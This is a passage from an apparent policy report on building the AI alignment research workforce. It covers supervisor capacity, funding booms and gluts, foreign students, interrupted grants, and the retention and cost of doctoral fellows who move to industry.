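If every supervisor took a fourth student, the intake would rise by only a third. To double it, the government would have to find 50 more supervisors as well, or ask the existing ones to take six students each. Some professors supervise six or more, but each student then gets less help.

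A rapid expansion can also use up supervisors' spare places. If each of the 100 supervisors has room for one more student, a government could fill all 100 places in the first year, but almost no more would open until those students finished four years later. Alternatively, it could use the same places to admit 25 extra students every year indefinitely.

Stanford HAI counts 4,220 tenure-track academics in computing and information departments in the United States and Canada in 2024–25. If 3% of them supervised alignment PhDs, with four students each at a time and 5.7 years per student, they could take about 89 new students a year. That equals a fifth of the 442 new AI PhDs in the two countries in 2024. The 3% is a guess, but the true share would have to be much higher for supervision to stop being a constraint. Ordinary hiring won't help much, since the number of tenure-track academics is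 projected to reach 4,721 in 2026–27, only 12% more than two years earlier.

Academics from nearby subjects are the quickest source of new supervisors. A statistician or cryptographer with a permanent job could start within a year, whereas a new PhD student would need most of a decade to reach the same position. The training centres recruited widely from nearby subjects, and most of their students ended up working on something other than alignment. A government could reduce the risk of this by pairing each newcomer with an alignment researcher. If co-supervising a student takes half as much time as supervising one alone, an alignment researcher who now supervises four students could co-supervise eight. The newcomers would also learn about alignment while supervising.

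### When AI professors leave for industry

Companies are hiring from the same small group of professors. Gofman and Jin (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, counted 211 full or partial departures of AI academics from universities between 2004 and 2018. In 149 cases the professor took a job in industry, and in the other 62 founded an AI startup. They then looked at what happened to the students, using a sample of 504 graduates of 84 North American universities who later founded AI companies.

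When more tenured professors left four to six years before students graduated, fewer of those students founded AI startups, and the startups raised less early funding. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity varies) in departures was associated with nearly 5% fewer founders and about 20% less funding. The effect was stronger for students with a master's or PhD, for departures from top-ten departments, and for professors of deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Departures one to three years before graduation had no clear effect.

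Gofman and Jin think students lost knowledge that they couldn't easily get elsewhere. Students who enrolled after a professor left never learned from that professor, while those already enrolled had at least started to. They also tested several other explanations. Universities that lost professors did not attract fewer winners of prestigious AI fellowships to their PhD programmes, so the best students do not seem to have gone elsewhere. Nor did the departures affect graduates who founded other kinds of technology company, which would be surprising if the whole university had been in decline.

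This is decent evidence that expert teachers matter in AI, but only indirect evidence about alignment. Founding a company is very different from doing good research, and a 5% loss is not huge. Departures were also not random, although the study's checks make some obvious objections less likely to hold. For a government, the delay may be the most useful finding. A university could lose its main alignment professor, keep filling its doctoral places, and see no fall in the quality of its graduates' work for several years.

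### When extra money raises pay

If a funder doubles its spending and the number of researchers stays the same, the researchers' pay doubles. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, puts this as a simple equation:

*E* = *N* × *w*

*E* is research spending, *N* is the number of scientists and engineers, and *w* is their average wage. The equation omits equipment for simplicity. Suppose alignment funders spend £100 million on 1,000 researchers at £100,000 each, then raise their budget to £150 million. If they can find only 100 more researchers that year, average pay rises to about £136,000. The new researchers would have cost £10 million at the old wage, so the other £40 million goes to higher pay.

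Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers*, used American wage data to test whether government research spending raises scientists' pay. Salaries make up most research spending, and the number of scientists changes slowly, so he expected much of any new government money to go into higher pay. Wages rose with government research spending, most clearly for scientists in defence-related fields. During the military build-up of 1980–84, federal research spending grew by 11% as a share of the economy. By Goolsbee's estimates, as Romer reports them, this raised physicists' pay by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' by 5%. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how well research funding works could be 30% to 50% too high. Companies without government money also had to pay the higher wages, so some of them probably did less research.

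Romer argued that for twenty years the United States had used tax credits and grants to encourage companies to hire researchers, without asking whether universities would train enough of them. To increase the supply, he proposed new fellowships of $20,000 a year for three years of graduate study, which students could take to any university. The government would offer them to a random selection of school-leavers who had done well in mathematics, on condition that they first took a science or engineering degree. Random selection would have let researchers measure how many extra scientists the fellowships produced, which is not possible with any of the alignment fellowships.

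Students respond to higher pay only if they know about it. Romer had an assistant start applications to 60 leading graduate programmes in science and engineering, and none sent the assistant information about graduates' salaries, even when asked. Seven of ten business schools included salary information in their application packs. An alignment funder could publish what its former fellows do and earn, which would cost almost nothing.

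Doctoral fellowships in alignment follow Romer's advice, but they still face the problem Goolsbee found. Each new student needs a supervisor, so funding students also increases demand for professors. If a government funds 300 places and the country has only a few dozen alignment academics, universities will bid against one another for the same people. Professors' salaries will rise, and students at the universities that are outbid may have nobody to supervise them.

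### Why shortages turn into gluts

Training delays can turn a shortage of researchers into a surplus. Freeman (1976), in *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers*, worked out how this happens, and economists still use his model. The National Academy of Engineering, in *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018), explains it with the founding of NASA in 1958, which suddenly increased demand for engineers:

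1. Employers want more engineers, but training takes about four years, so for now they can only compete for the existing ones. Pay jumps and people talk of a shortage.
2. The high pay attracts many students into engineering.
3. Those students graduate at about the same time. Pay falls, and people start to talk of a glut.
4. Fewer students choose engineering, which leads to another shortage about four years later.

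The name comes from the shape these steps trace on a graph of pay and numbers. In a later thesis, Syverson reran Freeman's model on figures for 1948–72 and extended it to 1986. He found that research spending and engineers' starting pay relative to other graduates' were important in explaining enrolment.

The cycle is weaker when students look ahead or employers can hire from abroad. PhD students find it harder to predict their job market than the engineering students in Freeman's model, because their careers are seven years away. Participants at a National Academies workshop pointed out that research funding also creates much of the demand for PhD students and postdocs, because professors need people to staff their projects. Demand for new scientists can therefore depend heavily on the choices of a few funders.

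Alignment funders who don't coordinate could create a glut of researchers, even if no student misjudges the job market. Suppose three foundations each notice in 2027 that the field will need 100 more researchers, and each pays for 100 doctoral places without telling the others. In the early 2030s, 300 graduates would compete for 100 jobs. The foundations could avoid this by publishing how many students they support and when those students are expected to graduate.

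### The doubling of the NIH budget

The most useful warning comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research. Its budget rose from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003 and then stopped growing. In *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences*, Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) report that NIH spending, adjusted for the rising cost of biomedical research, was 10.9% lower in 2007 than in 2004.

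Laboratories had responded to the boom by hiring many more postdocs, while the number of principal investigators, the scientists who lead laboratories, barely changed. When growth stopped, the postdocs competed for a small number of senior jobs. About three-quarters of postdocs had found academic jobs in the 1970s, but Freeman and Van Reenen expected no more than 20% to 30% of those in the 2000s to get an academic research post.

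Winning a first grant also became harder. Between 2003 and 2006, the number of NIH's main individual grants going to first-time winners fell from 1,720 to 1,384, while applications rose from 8,377 to 9,399, so the success rate dropped from 20.5% to 14.7%. Experienced researchers' success rate also fell, from 35.1% to 23.6%, but most of them already had a job that let them lead research. *Be Careful What You Wish For*, by the same two economists in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that the average age at a first main grant rose from 37.3 in the mid-1980s to 42.9 by 2005. The doubling didn't cause or reverse this rise.

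It is hard to tell how much extra science the money bought. The number of biomedical papers from American laboratories kept growing at about its earlier rate. Freeman and Van Reenen also cite a study by Jacob and Lefgren, who compared scientists who narrowly won or narrowly missed an NIH grant between 1980 and 2000. Winning made only a small difference to how much they published, though the difference was larger for younger scientists. Neither result shows that the doubling failed, because nobody knows what would have happened without it and paper counts don't measure quality.

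#### Why growth in training has to end

Even a well-planned expansion leads to a fall in training. Freeman and Van Reenen use an equation that economists normally apply to machinery:

*K*ₜ = *I*ₜ + (1 − *δ*) × *K*ₜ₋₁

If a field has 1,000 researchers and 5% leave each year, it needs 50 newcomers a year to stay the same size. To reach 2,000 in five years, growing by 200 a year, it needs 250 newcomers in the first year and 290 in the fifth. After that it needs only 100 a year to stay at 2,000, so the intake falls by almost two-thirds even though the field has not shrunk.

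Growing over ten years makes the fall gentler, from 195 newcomers to 100, and may also waste less. Freeman and Van Reenen assume that disruption rises faster than the number of people added, because opening five laboratories at once is more than five times as disruptive as opening one. If disruption rises with the square of the yearly increase, adding 100 researchers a year for ten years causes half as much total disruption as adding 200 a year for five. This comparison leaves out the harm from waiting, which could be very great if powerful AI arrives soon.

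### How far the comparison with alignment goes

Like biomedical science, alignment research requires long training and has a shortage of people to lead projects. It also depends on a few large funders, as biomedical science depends on NIH, so one funder's change of plan could leave many researchers looking for work. Extra funding is likely to raise pay most for research leads, because they are the hardest to replace. It should have little effect on doctoral students' pay, because funders usually set stipends themselves, so more money mostly pays for more students.

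A glut would probably hurt alignment graduates less than it hurt biologists. A biologist who had spent years as a postdoc often had few other ways to lead research, while someone with a PhD in machine learning can usually find a well-paid job at a technology company. But NIH's problems were visible because thousands of postdocs stayed and kept applying for grants. If alignment funding fell, the surplus researchers might leave for other work, and funders might not realise how much training they had wasted.

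Alignment can also recruit faster than physics could in the 1980s. The whole supply of physicists was nearly fixed, but alignment is a small part of machine learning and can attract people who already have most of the skills. Computing grew this way too, and the National Academies list people from other fields as one of its three main sources of workers, along with new graduates and foreign workers. Recruiting from other fields helps more with engineers and junior researchers than with research leads.

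Romer considered the objection that research money also buys equipment, but found that equipment made up only 5% to 7% of university research spending. Computing can make that share much higher in alignment, where a MATS fellow's computing budget can be more than twice the stipend. Funders can buy more computing time without waiting for anyone to finish a doctorate, and the field is too small to have much effect on the price. In the short term, extra money may therefore be better spent on equipping researchers than on adding more of them.

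Freeman and Van Reenen also advise funders to choose the younger of two equally good scientists, because the younger one has more years left to use what they learn from a project. This is sensible in biology, but in alignment it depends on how long human research will continue to matter. A funder who expects it to matter for ten more years should care less about an applicant's age.

### Foreign students

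When American universities expanded their doctoral programmes, foreigners filled many of the new places. Romer reports that PhDs in the natural sciences and engineering rose from about 12,500 in 1986 to 19,000 in 1995. The number going to US citizens grew from around 8,000 to 10,000, while the number going to everyone else doubled from 4,500 to 9,000. Much of the growth in postdocs during the NIH doubling also came from people born abroad, about half of whom had earned their PhDs outside the United States.

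The United States would find it difficult to repeat this now. According to Stanford HAI, 55% of American PhD graduates in AI software subjects in 2024 were nonresidents. It expects their numbers to fall because the federal government has revoked student visas and discouraged foreign students from enrolling. Agarwal's *Study Shows Early-Career Scientists in the U.S. Are Rethinking Their Future*, an article for an association of research universities, reports that the number of visas issued to international students fell by a third in 2025. It also attributes a 15% drop in doctoral admissions at major research universities to uncertain federal funding.

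If the number of nonresident AI graduates also fell by a third, the total would fall by 18%, and the number of resident graduates would have to rise by about 41% to make up the difference. Resident students have not responded nearly that fast before. The visa figure covers every subject and level of study, so the fall among AI doctoral students could be smaller or larger. A typical student who started in autumn 2025 will graduate in about 2031, so a smaller intake will not show up in graduation figures for years.

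Some researchers already in the United States are thinking of leaving. *Before the Exodus* (Azoulay, Sadun and Scur, 2026) surveyed 916 biomedical PhD students and postdocs shortly after the government began to disrupt science funding in early 2025. It asked how likely they were to stay in academia and in the country, and how they had felt about both six months earlier. Agarwal reports that the share expecting to stay in academia fell from 66% to 44%, and the share expecting to stay in the country from 93% to 72%. Plans to stay fell further among foreign researchers than among Americans.

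People asked to remember how they felt may exaggerate the change. The researchers could check this, because they had interviewed about a quarter of the respondents before the end of 2024. A bigger worry is that people may not act on the plans they state, especially a few weeks after a shock. The survey also covered biomedical scientists, who depend heavily on federal grants. AI students can get more money from companies, so they may worry less about funding, but they also have more chances to leave universities. The results on leaving the country are probably more useful to an alignment funder, since foreign students in any subject need a visa.

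A student who avoids the United States could still study alignment, in Toronto or Cambridge instead of Berkeley, and a British or Canadian funder could gain good applicants by offering places quickly. But those universities will also need enough supervisors, and the number of supervisors won't rise just because more students suddenly apply.

### Interrupted funding

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project fund shows how quickly a government can fund alignment research. The institute launched it on 30 July 2025 and closed applications on 10 September, according to its *How to apply* page. By February 2026, the institute and its partners had awarded grants to 60 projects. The fund had more than £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, so the average grant was about £450,000.

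In February, the UK government promised in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* that the next round would open in the summer, but it did not. By August, the AI Security Institute had told applicants in *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. The Future of Life Institute paused its doctoral fellowships in the same year, so people hoping to enter the field lost two possible sources of funding.

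A researcher who misses one round of project grants can often wait or apply elsewhere, but a doctoral student needs four years of support, and a university that admits one has to know where the money for the later years will come from. If a programme depends on a yearly budget with an 80% chance of renewal each time, the chance that it survives all three renewals is only 51%. A careful university would either refuse to admit students on those terms or admit only as many as it could promise to support itself if the budget were not renewed.

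The solution is to set aside the full cost of each student's doctorate when the student starts. At UKRI's minimum rates, £1 million would pay for 36 students for one year or nine students for four years. Nine is a less impressive number to announce, but those students would all have the funding to finish. UKRI's long grants already give its training centres this security. Freeman and Van Reenen similarly suggest that universities save a small part of each ordinary research grant to support researchers when budgets stop growing.

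The institute's other grants are also a poor fit for doctorates. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes a Challenge Fund that offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project and normally pays monthly in arrears, after researchers report on agreed milestones. The smaller amount would cover a postdoc for several months, and the larger a whole British studentship. But a student may reach few milestones in a first year of courses and failed experiments.

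#### What 800 applications show

The AI Security Institute's Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in thirteen of all applications. One could reasonably conclude that the field has hundreds of capable researchers who lack only money.

Most of the 800 applications are better evidence of demand for grants than of capacity to train doctoral students. The official call invited people who were "just beginning to explore" alignment, as well as experts. The initial applications were expressions of interest, which take much less work than full proposals, and the institute planned to decide on them a week after the deadline. There were fewer than two applications per institution on average, so many applicants may have been the only person in their department interested in alignment. They might do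 excellent research with a grant, but a doctoral student who joined them would have few others to learn from.

Application numbers can also rise without any increase in capacity. After NIH cut the number of new awards, scientists submitted more proposals, and by 2007 successful applicants were submitting about two proposals for each award they won. If alignment funding becomes scarcer, the next fund may receive well over 800 applications for the same reason.

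The 41 shortlisted projects that were not funded are a better guide. Reviewers had already judged them on relevance, feasibility and the strength of the team, and at the average grant they would have cost about £18 million. Some must have failed the later, more detailed review for good reasons, so the field could probably have used somewhat less than that straight away. This doesn't show how many students the teams could train. Before any government decides how many places to fund, the institute could ask the 101 shortlisted teams how many doctoral students they supervise now and how many more they could take.

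## Where graduates go, and when a move to industry is a loss

Most new AI PhDs take jobs in industry, and a funder of alignment doctorates should expect many of its students to do the same. Some of these moves are little loss to the funder, because the graduate joins a safety team. But a graduate who helps a company build a more capable model has left the field and may be making alignment harder.

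### The first job

The number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose between 2022 and 2024, and universities hired most of the additional graduates. Stanford HAI takes its figures from the Taulbee Survey, a yearly survey of computing departments. The government numbers in the table were calculated by subtraction and the shares by division.

| Year | Industry | Academia | Government | Total | Industry's share |
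|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 76 | 72 | 6 | 154 | 49% |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 3 | 362 | 77% |
| 2023 | 278 | 103 | 7 | 388 | 72% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 9 | 442 | 65% |

Companies hired almost the same number of new AI PhDs in each of the last three years, so their share fell as the total grew. Stanford HAI writes in its highlights that the share going to industry has stayed flat, but only the number has. It also credits academia with all of the growth, although academia took only 66 of the 80 extra graduates. Another of its charts shows industry's share in 2024 as 62.75%, calculated from a larger total of about 459 that includes graduates who were self-employed, unemployed or in some other situation.

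Stanford HAI thinks these figures challenge the idea of a brain drain from universities. They do show that universities can still attract new PhDs, but industry takes about two in three, and the survey records only the first job. Many academic first jobs are postdocs, and someone who started one in 2024 may join a company in 2026. We also can't tell whether more graduates wanted to stay in universities or companies stopped increasing their hiring. If company hiring grows again, the academic share could fall as quickly as it rose.

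### Leaving a university later

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) traced 42,000 AI researchers in the United States by matching their papers to confidential employment records from 2001 to 2021. By 2019, 68% worked in industry, up from 48% in 2001. "Industry" here means almost any employer other than a college or university, including hospitals. A researcher who left Berkeley for an alignment non-profit would count as having moved to industry.

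Pay for top earners in AI research has risen much faster in industry than in universities. Between 2001 and 2021, the earnings of the best-paid 1% rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million in industry and from $301,000 to $392,000 in universities (all in 2015 dollars).

The share of academic AI researchers under 40 who moved to industry also rose, from about 4.4% in 2010 to 6.6% in 2021. If 6.6% left every year and nobody returned, a group would lose 29% of its members in five years and about half in ten. The real loss of trained staff is probably smaller. Akcigit and colleagues count people as researchers from their first paper, so some of the leavers must have been PhD students taking a first job. About 70% of leavers stayed in industry over the next five years, which suggests that a fair number came back.

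Akcigit and colleagues compared people who left academia with people of the same age and field who moved between universities. This is fairer than comparing them with people who stayed put, because people who change jobs may differ from those who don't. Three years after the move, the leavers were writing about 65% fewer papers a year than expected from the comparison. They were also winning about six times as many patents, although most academics start with very few.

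The fall in publishing was smaller at six large technology companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta and Microsoft). *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) compared researchers who joined these companies with others who took tenure-track university jobs, which can become permanent. Five years later, the company researchers were publishing about 57% fewer papers a year relative to the university group, and 46% fewer on AI. The fall may have been smaller partly because some of the six companies run large laboratories that publish a lot, while most employers in the other dataset probably don't.

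Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that moves to the six companies reduce the number of publicly available AI papers by about 1,050 a year. They warn that this estimate is too high if researchers publish more than usual to attract offers just before they move. Most of the missing papers were not among the best. Researchers who joined the companies became relatively more likely to publish AI papers in the top tenth by citations, though less likely to do so in other areas of computer science.

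Neither study separates safety teams from the rest of a company, and the six companies don't include OpenAI or Anthropic. An alignment funder should probably expect graduates to publish about half as much after moving to industry. The drop could be much smaller on a safety team that encourages publication, or larger on a secretive one.

### Why good papers attract job offers

A company can't easily tell how good a student's research is, so it relies partly on decisions by conference reviewers. Miserocchi and colleagues estimated how much one accepted paper changes a career. They used records from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference that has published all its submissions, reviews and decisions since 2017.

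Acceptance at such a conference depends partly on luck. ICLR's reviewers score each paper from 1 to 10, and 6 means a marginal acceptance. Editors reject most papers that average below 5 and accept more than 80% of those above 6.5, but papers in between may be accepted or rejected. In a 2014 experiment, NeurIPS sent some papers to two separate sets of reviewers, and one set rejected about 60% of the papers that the other accepted.

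Miserocchi and colleagues compared successful and unsuccessful authors among about 18,000 people who first submitted a paper to ICLR between 2017 and 2020. Successful authors had higher reviewer scores and were more likely to have worked at a top company before, so a simple comparison would be misleading. The economists therefore gave more weight to unsuccessful authors who resembled the successful ones in reviewer scores, age, education, earlier publications and job history. They then followed both groups' careers through online professional profiles.

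Among people who did not already work at one of the six companies, an accepted paper raised the chance of working at one by about 3 percentage points a year later, and by between 4.5 and 6.7 points in the following two years. The effect was largest for students and postdocs, at 9.4 points by the third year. Successful authors were no more likely than others to report having a job, so the effect doesn't seem to come from their keeping their profiles more up to date. Accepted papers still scored 0.38 points higher on average after the weighting, so a little of the effect may come from real differences in quality.

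Acceptance affected men and women differently. For male students and postdocs, it made a job at one of the six companies more likely and had no clear effect on getting a tenure-track post. For women, it raised the chance of a tenure-track post by about 7 percentage points within two years and had no lasting effect on moves to the companies. The results for women are less certain because the comparison included only 728 women, against 2,354 men.

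A funder of doctorates chooses students who are likely to publish well and gives them time and computing to do so, but these results suggest that good papers also help companies recruit the students. If 100 funded students each had a paper accepted, and acceptance had the average effect, about nine more of them would be at one of the six companies three years later. Alignment students may be especially easy to recruit because they mostly publish at AI conferences. Miserocchi and colleagues found that AI papers written before graduation predicted jobs at top companies, while papers in other areas of computer science predicted academic jobs.

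A funder can't sensibly respond by asking students to publish less, because the same paper that attracts a product team can also help its author get a place on a safety team or a faculty job. The effect on students and postdocs began in the year of the conference and grew over the next three years. A funder that wants to keep someone in a university should therefore discuss a postdoc soon after the first major paper, since a company may have made an offer by the time the student submits a thesis.

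### What happened to the fellows

The Open Phil and Buterin fellowships have together supported 51 doctoral students, but their public lists include little information about what the students did afterwards. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* (2018) profiles seven fellows at the time of their award, and the later class pages do the same. The Future of Life Institute lists a current job for only one of its 15 Buterin fellows, Zhijing Jin, who is an assistant professor at Toronto.

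Public biographies show what four others did, and how hard some careers are to classify:

- Adam Gleave was in the fifth year of his PhD at Berkeley when he joined the 2022 class, according to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2022 Class* (2022). He went on to help lead FAR.AI, the safety non-profit he co-founded.
- Aditi Raghunathan, a 2018 fellow, finished her PhD in 2021 and became an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Schmidt Sciences' *Aditi Raghunathan* describes her work as building machine learning systems that come with guarantees of reliability.
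- Felix Berkenkamp, also from 2018, became a research scientist at the engineering company Bosch. Bosch's *Felix Berkenkamp* lists safe exploration among his subjects, meaning ways for a system to learn by trial and error without doing anything dangerous.
- Chris Maddison, another 2018 fellow, has two employers. University of Toronto's *Chris J. Maddison* gives him as an assistant professor and a research scientist at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, working on general methods in machine learning.

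The table sorts these people by main employer, then by research topic. It counts Maddison's university post as his main job, which is debatable because the University of Toronto also lists him as on leave from its statistics department.

| Fellow | Class | Type of employer | Safety work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Gleave | 2022 | Non-profit | Yes, including alignment |
| Zhijing Jin | 2022 | University | Yes, on language models |
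| Aditi Raghunathan | 2018 | University | Yes, in the wide sense |
| Felix Berkenkamp | 2018 | Company, not frontier | Partly, in the wide sense |
| Chris Maddison | 2018 | University and frontier company | Probably not |

Two of the five stayed in AI safety by a strict definition, and four by a generous one. Five people are far too few to give a retention rate, and they aren't typical, because the sample favours university staff, who usually have public biographies, over company researchers, many of whom don't. The table therefore doesn't show that few fellows joined frontier companies.

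Maddison's case also shows why a funder needs to know what fellows were doing before the fellowship. He was already a research scientist at DeepMind when he won it, so Open Philanthropy did not lose him to industry. Catherine, an Open Philanthropy employee, wrote in an online discussion that the fellows were mostly not early-career "AI safety" researchers. A fair retention rate would count only fellows who were working on safety when they graduated, because those who never worked on it can't leave it.

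#### How to do a full count

A funder could probably trace the other 46 fellows in a few days. Useful categories would be safety work at a frontier company, other work at a frontier company, academia, government or non-profits, other industries, current students, and unknown. Employer and topic should be separate columns, because a professor may have left the field and a company researcher may still be working in it.

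Staff at frontier companies are the hardest group to classify. A job title such as "research scientist" doesn't show whether someone works on safety, so the funder would need to look at recent papers or ask the person. If it's still unclear, recording "unknown" is better than guessing. The four Buterin fellows from 2024 and 2025 are probably still studying, so the retention rate should exclude them until they have had a chance to leave.

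Alumni whose careers are unknown can change the result a lot. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay estimated that about 80% of the short-programme alumni he found were in AI safety, but he thought he had found only a third to a half of all alumni. If he found half, the true share could be between 40% and 90%, depending on what the others do. A funder has its own fellows' names and email addresses, so it should be able to trace a much larger share of them.

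### Is a company safety job a loss?

A company safety job offers the unreleased models and computing power that university researchers lack. An interpretability researcher who suspects that a model's explanations leave out what really produced its answers can examine its internal workings, compare versions from different stages of training and ask for changes before release. She can also explain her results directly to the people who decide when to release a model, whom an outsider might never reach, although they may still ignore her.

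A company safety team's methods can also go straight into a widely used product. If a few companies build the most dangerous systems, some very good alignment researchers need to work there. A funder that counted all of these researchers as losses would ignore one of the main ways its research could prevent harm.

The arguments against these jobs are also serious, and the best documented is probably the fall in published work. A safety result that stays inside one company can't help its competitors, and outside researchers can't check it. Some results, such as a new way to get round a model's safeguards, may be more useful if kept private, but most methods for making models safer would do more good if every company had them.

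Universities also lose possible supervisors. A professor with four students at a time, each taking 5.7 years, produces about seven PhDs a decade. But Miserocchi and colleagues found that only about 15% of computer science researchers who finished PhDs in 2020 were on the tenure track three years later. At that rate, the field loses about one future PhD per decade, on average, when a new graduate joins a company. When an established professor leaves, it loses all seven, unless the university hires another alignment specialist. Funders should therefore worry much more about companies hiring professors than new graduates.

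Company researchers have a conflict of interest too, because their pay often includes shares. A researcher whose savings depend on a product's success may find it hard to recommend delaying it or to criticise the company in public. University researchers can have similar conflicts. Akcigit and colleagues found that a growing share of AI academics' income comes from second jobs, and their data miss most consulting work. A professor who consults for a frontier company has a smaller financial interest in it than a full-time employee, but the public may know less about that interest.

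The last worry is drift into work that makes models more capable. A company can move a safety researcher to another team at a busy time, and the researcher may like the new work or find that it leads to promotion. Safety methods can also have commercial uses. Alignment researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, and companies then used it to make chatbots much more appealing to customers. Drift seems uncommon among alumni of short programmes, since Clay found few of them at frontier companies outside the safety teams. But his figures cover a single point in time, so they don't show how many people changed teams after joining.

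A safety job at a company does not always seem to be a loss. It depends on whether the researcher can publish, whether the team has any influence over releases, and what the researcher would have done otherwise. A funder could ask former fellows about all three in a short yearly survey. It could also encourage those who join companies to negotiate permission to publish safety results or to co-supervise a doctoral student, which would reduce two of the main drawbacks of moving to industry.

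### The Buterin pledge

The Future of Life Institute is much stricter about company jobs. It wants a research community free from financial conflicts of interest, and it considers a move from its fellowship to certain companies a net negative for humanity, even if the fellow joins a safety team. Fellows must confirm that they know the institute's view, though they don't have to share it. They also promise to donate half of their gross compensation each month if they take such a job within two years of completing the fellowship.

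The pledge covers companies that are racing to build AI at or beyond human level and are not pushing for strong, binding regulation. The institute names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The donation includes half of any bonus or stock options and goes to a charity that both the fellow and the institute accept. The two-year limit applies to when the job starts, and the institute sets no end date for the donations. A fellow could avoid the pledge by spending two years as a postdoc first, which would at least give the field two more years of independent work.

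The pledge would probably discourage an average researcher from moving to industry more than it would a top earner. Akcigit and colleagues found that between 2011 and 2021, men in AI earned an average of $158,000 in industry and $93,000 in universities, in 2015 dollars. Women earned $113,000 and $77,000. For both, half of the industry average is less than the university average, so an average researcher who kept the pledge would lose money by moving. The top 1% earned $1.94 million in industry, and half of that is still about two and a half times what the top 1% earned in universities. Frontier companies probably pay well above the industry average, so many fellows would still earn more there.

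A fellow who keeps the pledge could also fund other people's training. Someone earning $436,000 would give away $218,000 a year, the average cost of a whole Open Phil award. If the charity spent that money on doctorates, it could support a new student every year. A fellow who believes company safety work is valuable can therefore take the job and still do something the institute approves of.

There seems to be no public evidence on whether the pledge has changed anyone's decision. Comparing the 10 people who held only a Buterin fellowship with the 36 who held only an Open Phil one would be weak evidence, because the groups are small and early Buterin fellows may not have signed the pledge. People who want to work at a frontier company may also avoid applying. Retention could then be excellent even if the pledge persuaded no one to turn down a company job, and the institute would have lost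 some good applicants.

#### Return-of-service rules

Other professions have return-of-service rules, under which students repay a grant by working in a particular kind of job for a fixed time. Governments use these rules to bring doctors to places that have too few. In the United States, a federal TEACH Grant for trainee teachers becomes a loan unless they spend four years teaching a shortage subject in schools that serve low-income families.

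An official can check such jobs against a list of schools or clinics. A funder of alignment research would have to judge each job separately and reassess it as projects changed. It would also have to decide in advance whether a job on a company safety team counts, which funders disagree about.

Even an obligation that nearly everyone fulfils may have achieved little, because people who accept it are more likely to have wanted the required work from the start. A better test is to compare their work after the obligation ends with that of similar people who trained without one. Someone who leaves as soon as it ends has added a few years of work, which may be worth having but is much less than a career.

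A repayment rule would also be a weak deterrent in AI, because a company that wants someone enough can pay the debt for them. The average Open Phil award of $218,000 is about 11% of one year's pay for the top 1% of industry researchers. The rule would mainly constrain graduates with less generous offers, including some who wanted to join a small safety organisation that the funder had overlooked when approving employers.

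Offering money to fellows who stay would avoid most of these problems. A funder could promise each fellow a research budget for the first two years after the PhD, to spend at any university, non-profit or government body that let them continue safety work. The funder would pay nothing for fellows who left, and the money would arrive at about the time companies make their offers. It would not match a large company salary, but it might persuade someone undecided to stay.

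### Cost per retained researcher

A funder can combine the losses at each stage into one figure:

*cost per retained researcher* = *cost per award* ÷ (*completion rate* × *retention* × *counterfactual share*)

Retention here covers only people who finish the doctorate, five years later, and the counterfactual share covers only those who stay in the field.

The table uses $218,000 for an average Open Phil award and £108,000 for a four-year British studentship. The middle completion rate, EPSRC's 75%, comes from data, and the other rates are assumptions.

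| Case | Completion | Retention | Counterfactual share | Researchers added per 100 awards | Open Phil award | British studentship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low cost | 90% | 80% | 50% | 36 | $610,000 | £300,000 |
| Middle | 75% | 60% | 30% | 13.5 | $1.6 million | £800,000 |
| High cost | 70% | 40% | 10% | 2.8 | $7.8 million | £3.9 million |

The high-cost case is about 13 times as expensive as the low-cost one, although the awards cost the same. Most of the difference comes from the counterfactual share, which varies by a factor of five. Retention varies by a factor of two, and completion by much less. A funder with limited money for evaluation should therefore spend most of it finding out what its fellows would have done without the award.

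The formula can overestimate the number of added researchers if a funder takes each rate from a different source. Suppose 50 of 100 awards go to students who were already committed to alignment and 50 go to students who chose it because of the award. If 80% of the committed graduates stay in the field and 40% of the newcomers do, overall retention is 60%. Using that figure with a 50% counterfactual share and 75% completion gives 22.5 added researchers, at about $970,000 each. But only the newcomers count as added, so the correct number is 50 × 75% × 40%, or 15, at about $1.45 million each. The funder can avoid this error by measuring the counterfactual share among the graduates who stayed, which is one third here.

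To count students who drop out to do safety research, a funder can replace the first two rates with the share of all award-holders doing safety work after a set number of years.

How the funder values company jobs can matter as much as any of these rates. Suppose that five years after graduation, 35% of graduates do safety work in universities, government or non-profits, 25% work on safety teams at frontier companies, and the rest have left the field. The table shows the cost of adding the equivalent of one safety researcher outside the companies, assuming 75% completion, a 50% counterfactual share and the average Open Phil award.

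| Value of a company safety researcher, compared with one elsewhere | Effective retention | Cost per retained researcher |
|---|---|---|
| One and a half times as much | 72.5% | $800,000 |
| The same | 60% | $970,000 |
| Nothing | 35% | $1.7 million |
| Equal harm | 10% | $5.8 million |

Suppose a pledge persuaded ten of those 25 company researchers to do safety work elsewhere. For a funder who thinks company safety jobs do as much harm as safety work elsewhere does good, the cost would fall from $5.8 million to $1.9 million. For a funder who thinks company safety jobs are worth one and a half times as much as safety work elsewhere, it would rise from $800,000 to about $860,000.

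## What a delayed return is worth under different AI timelines

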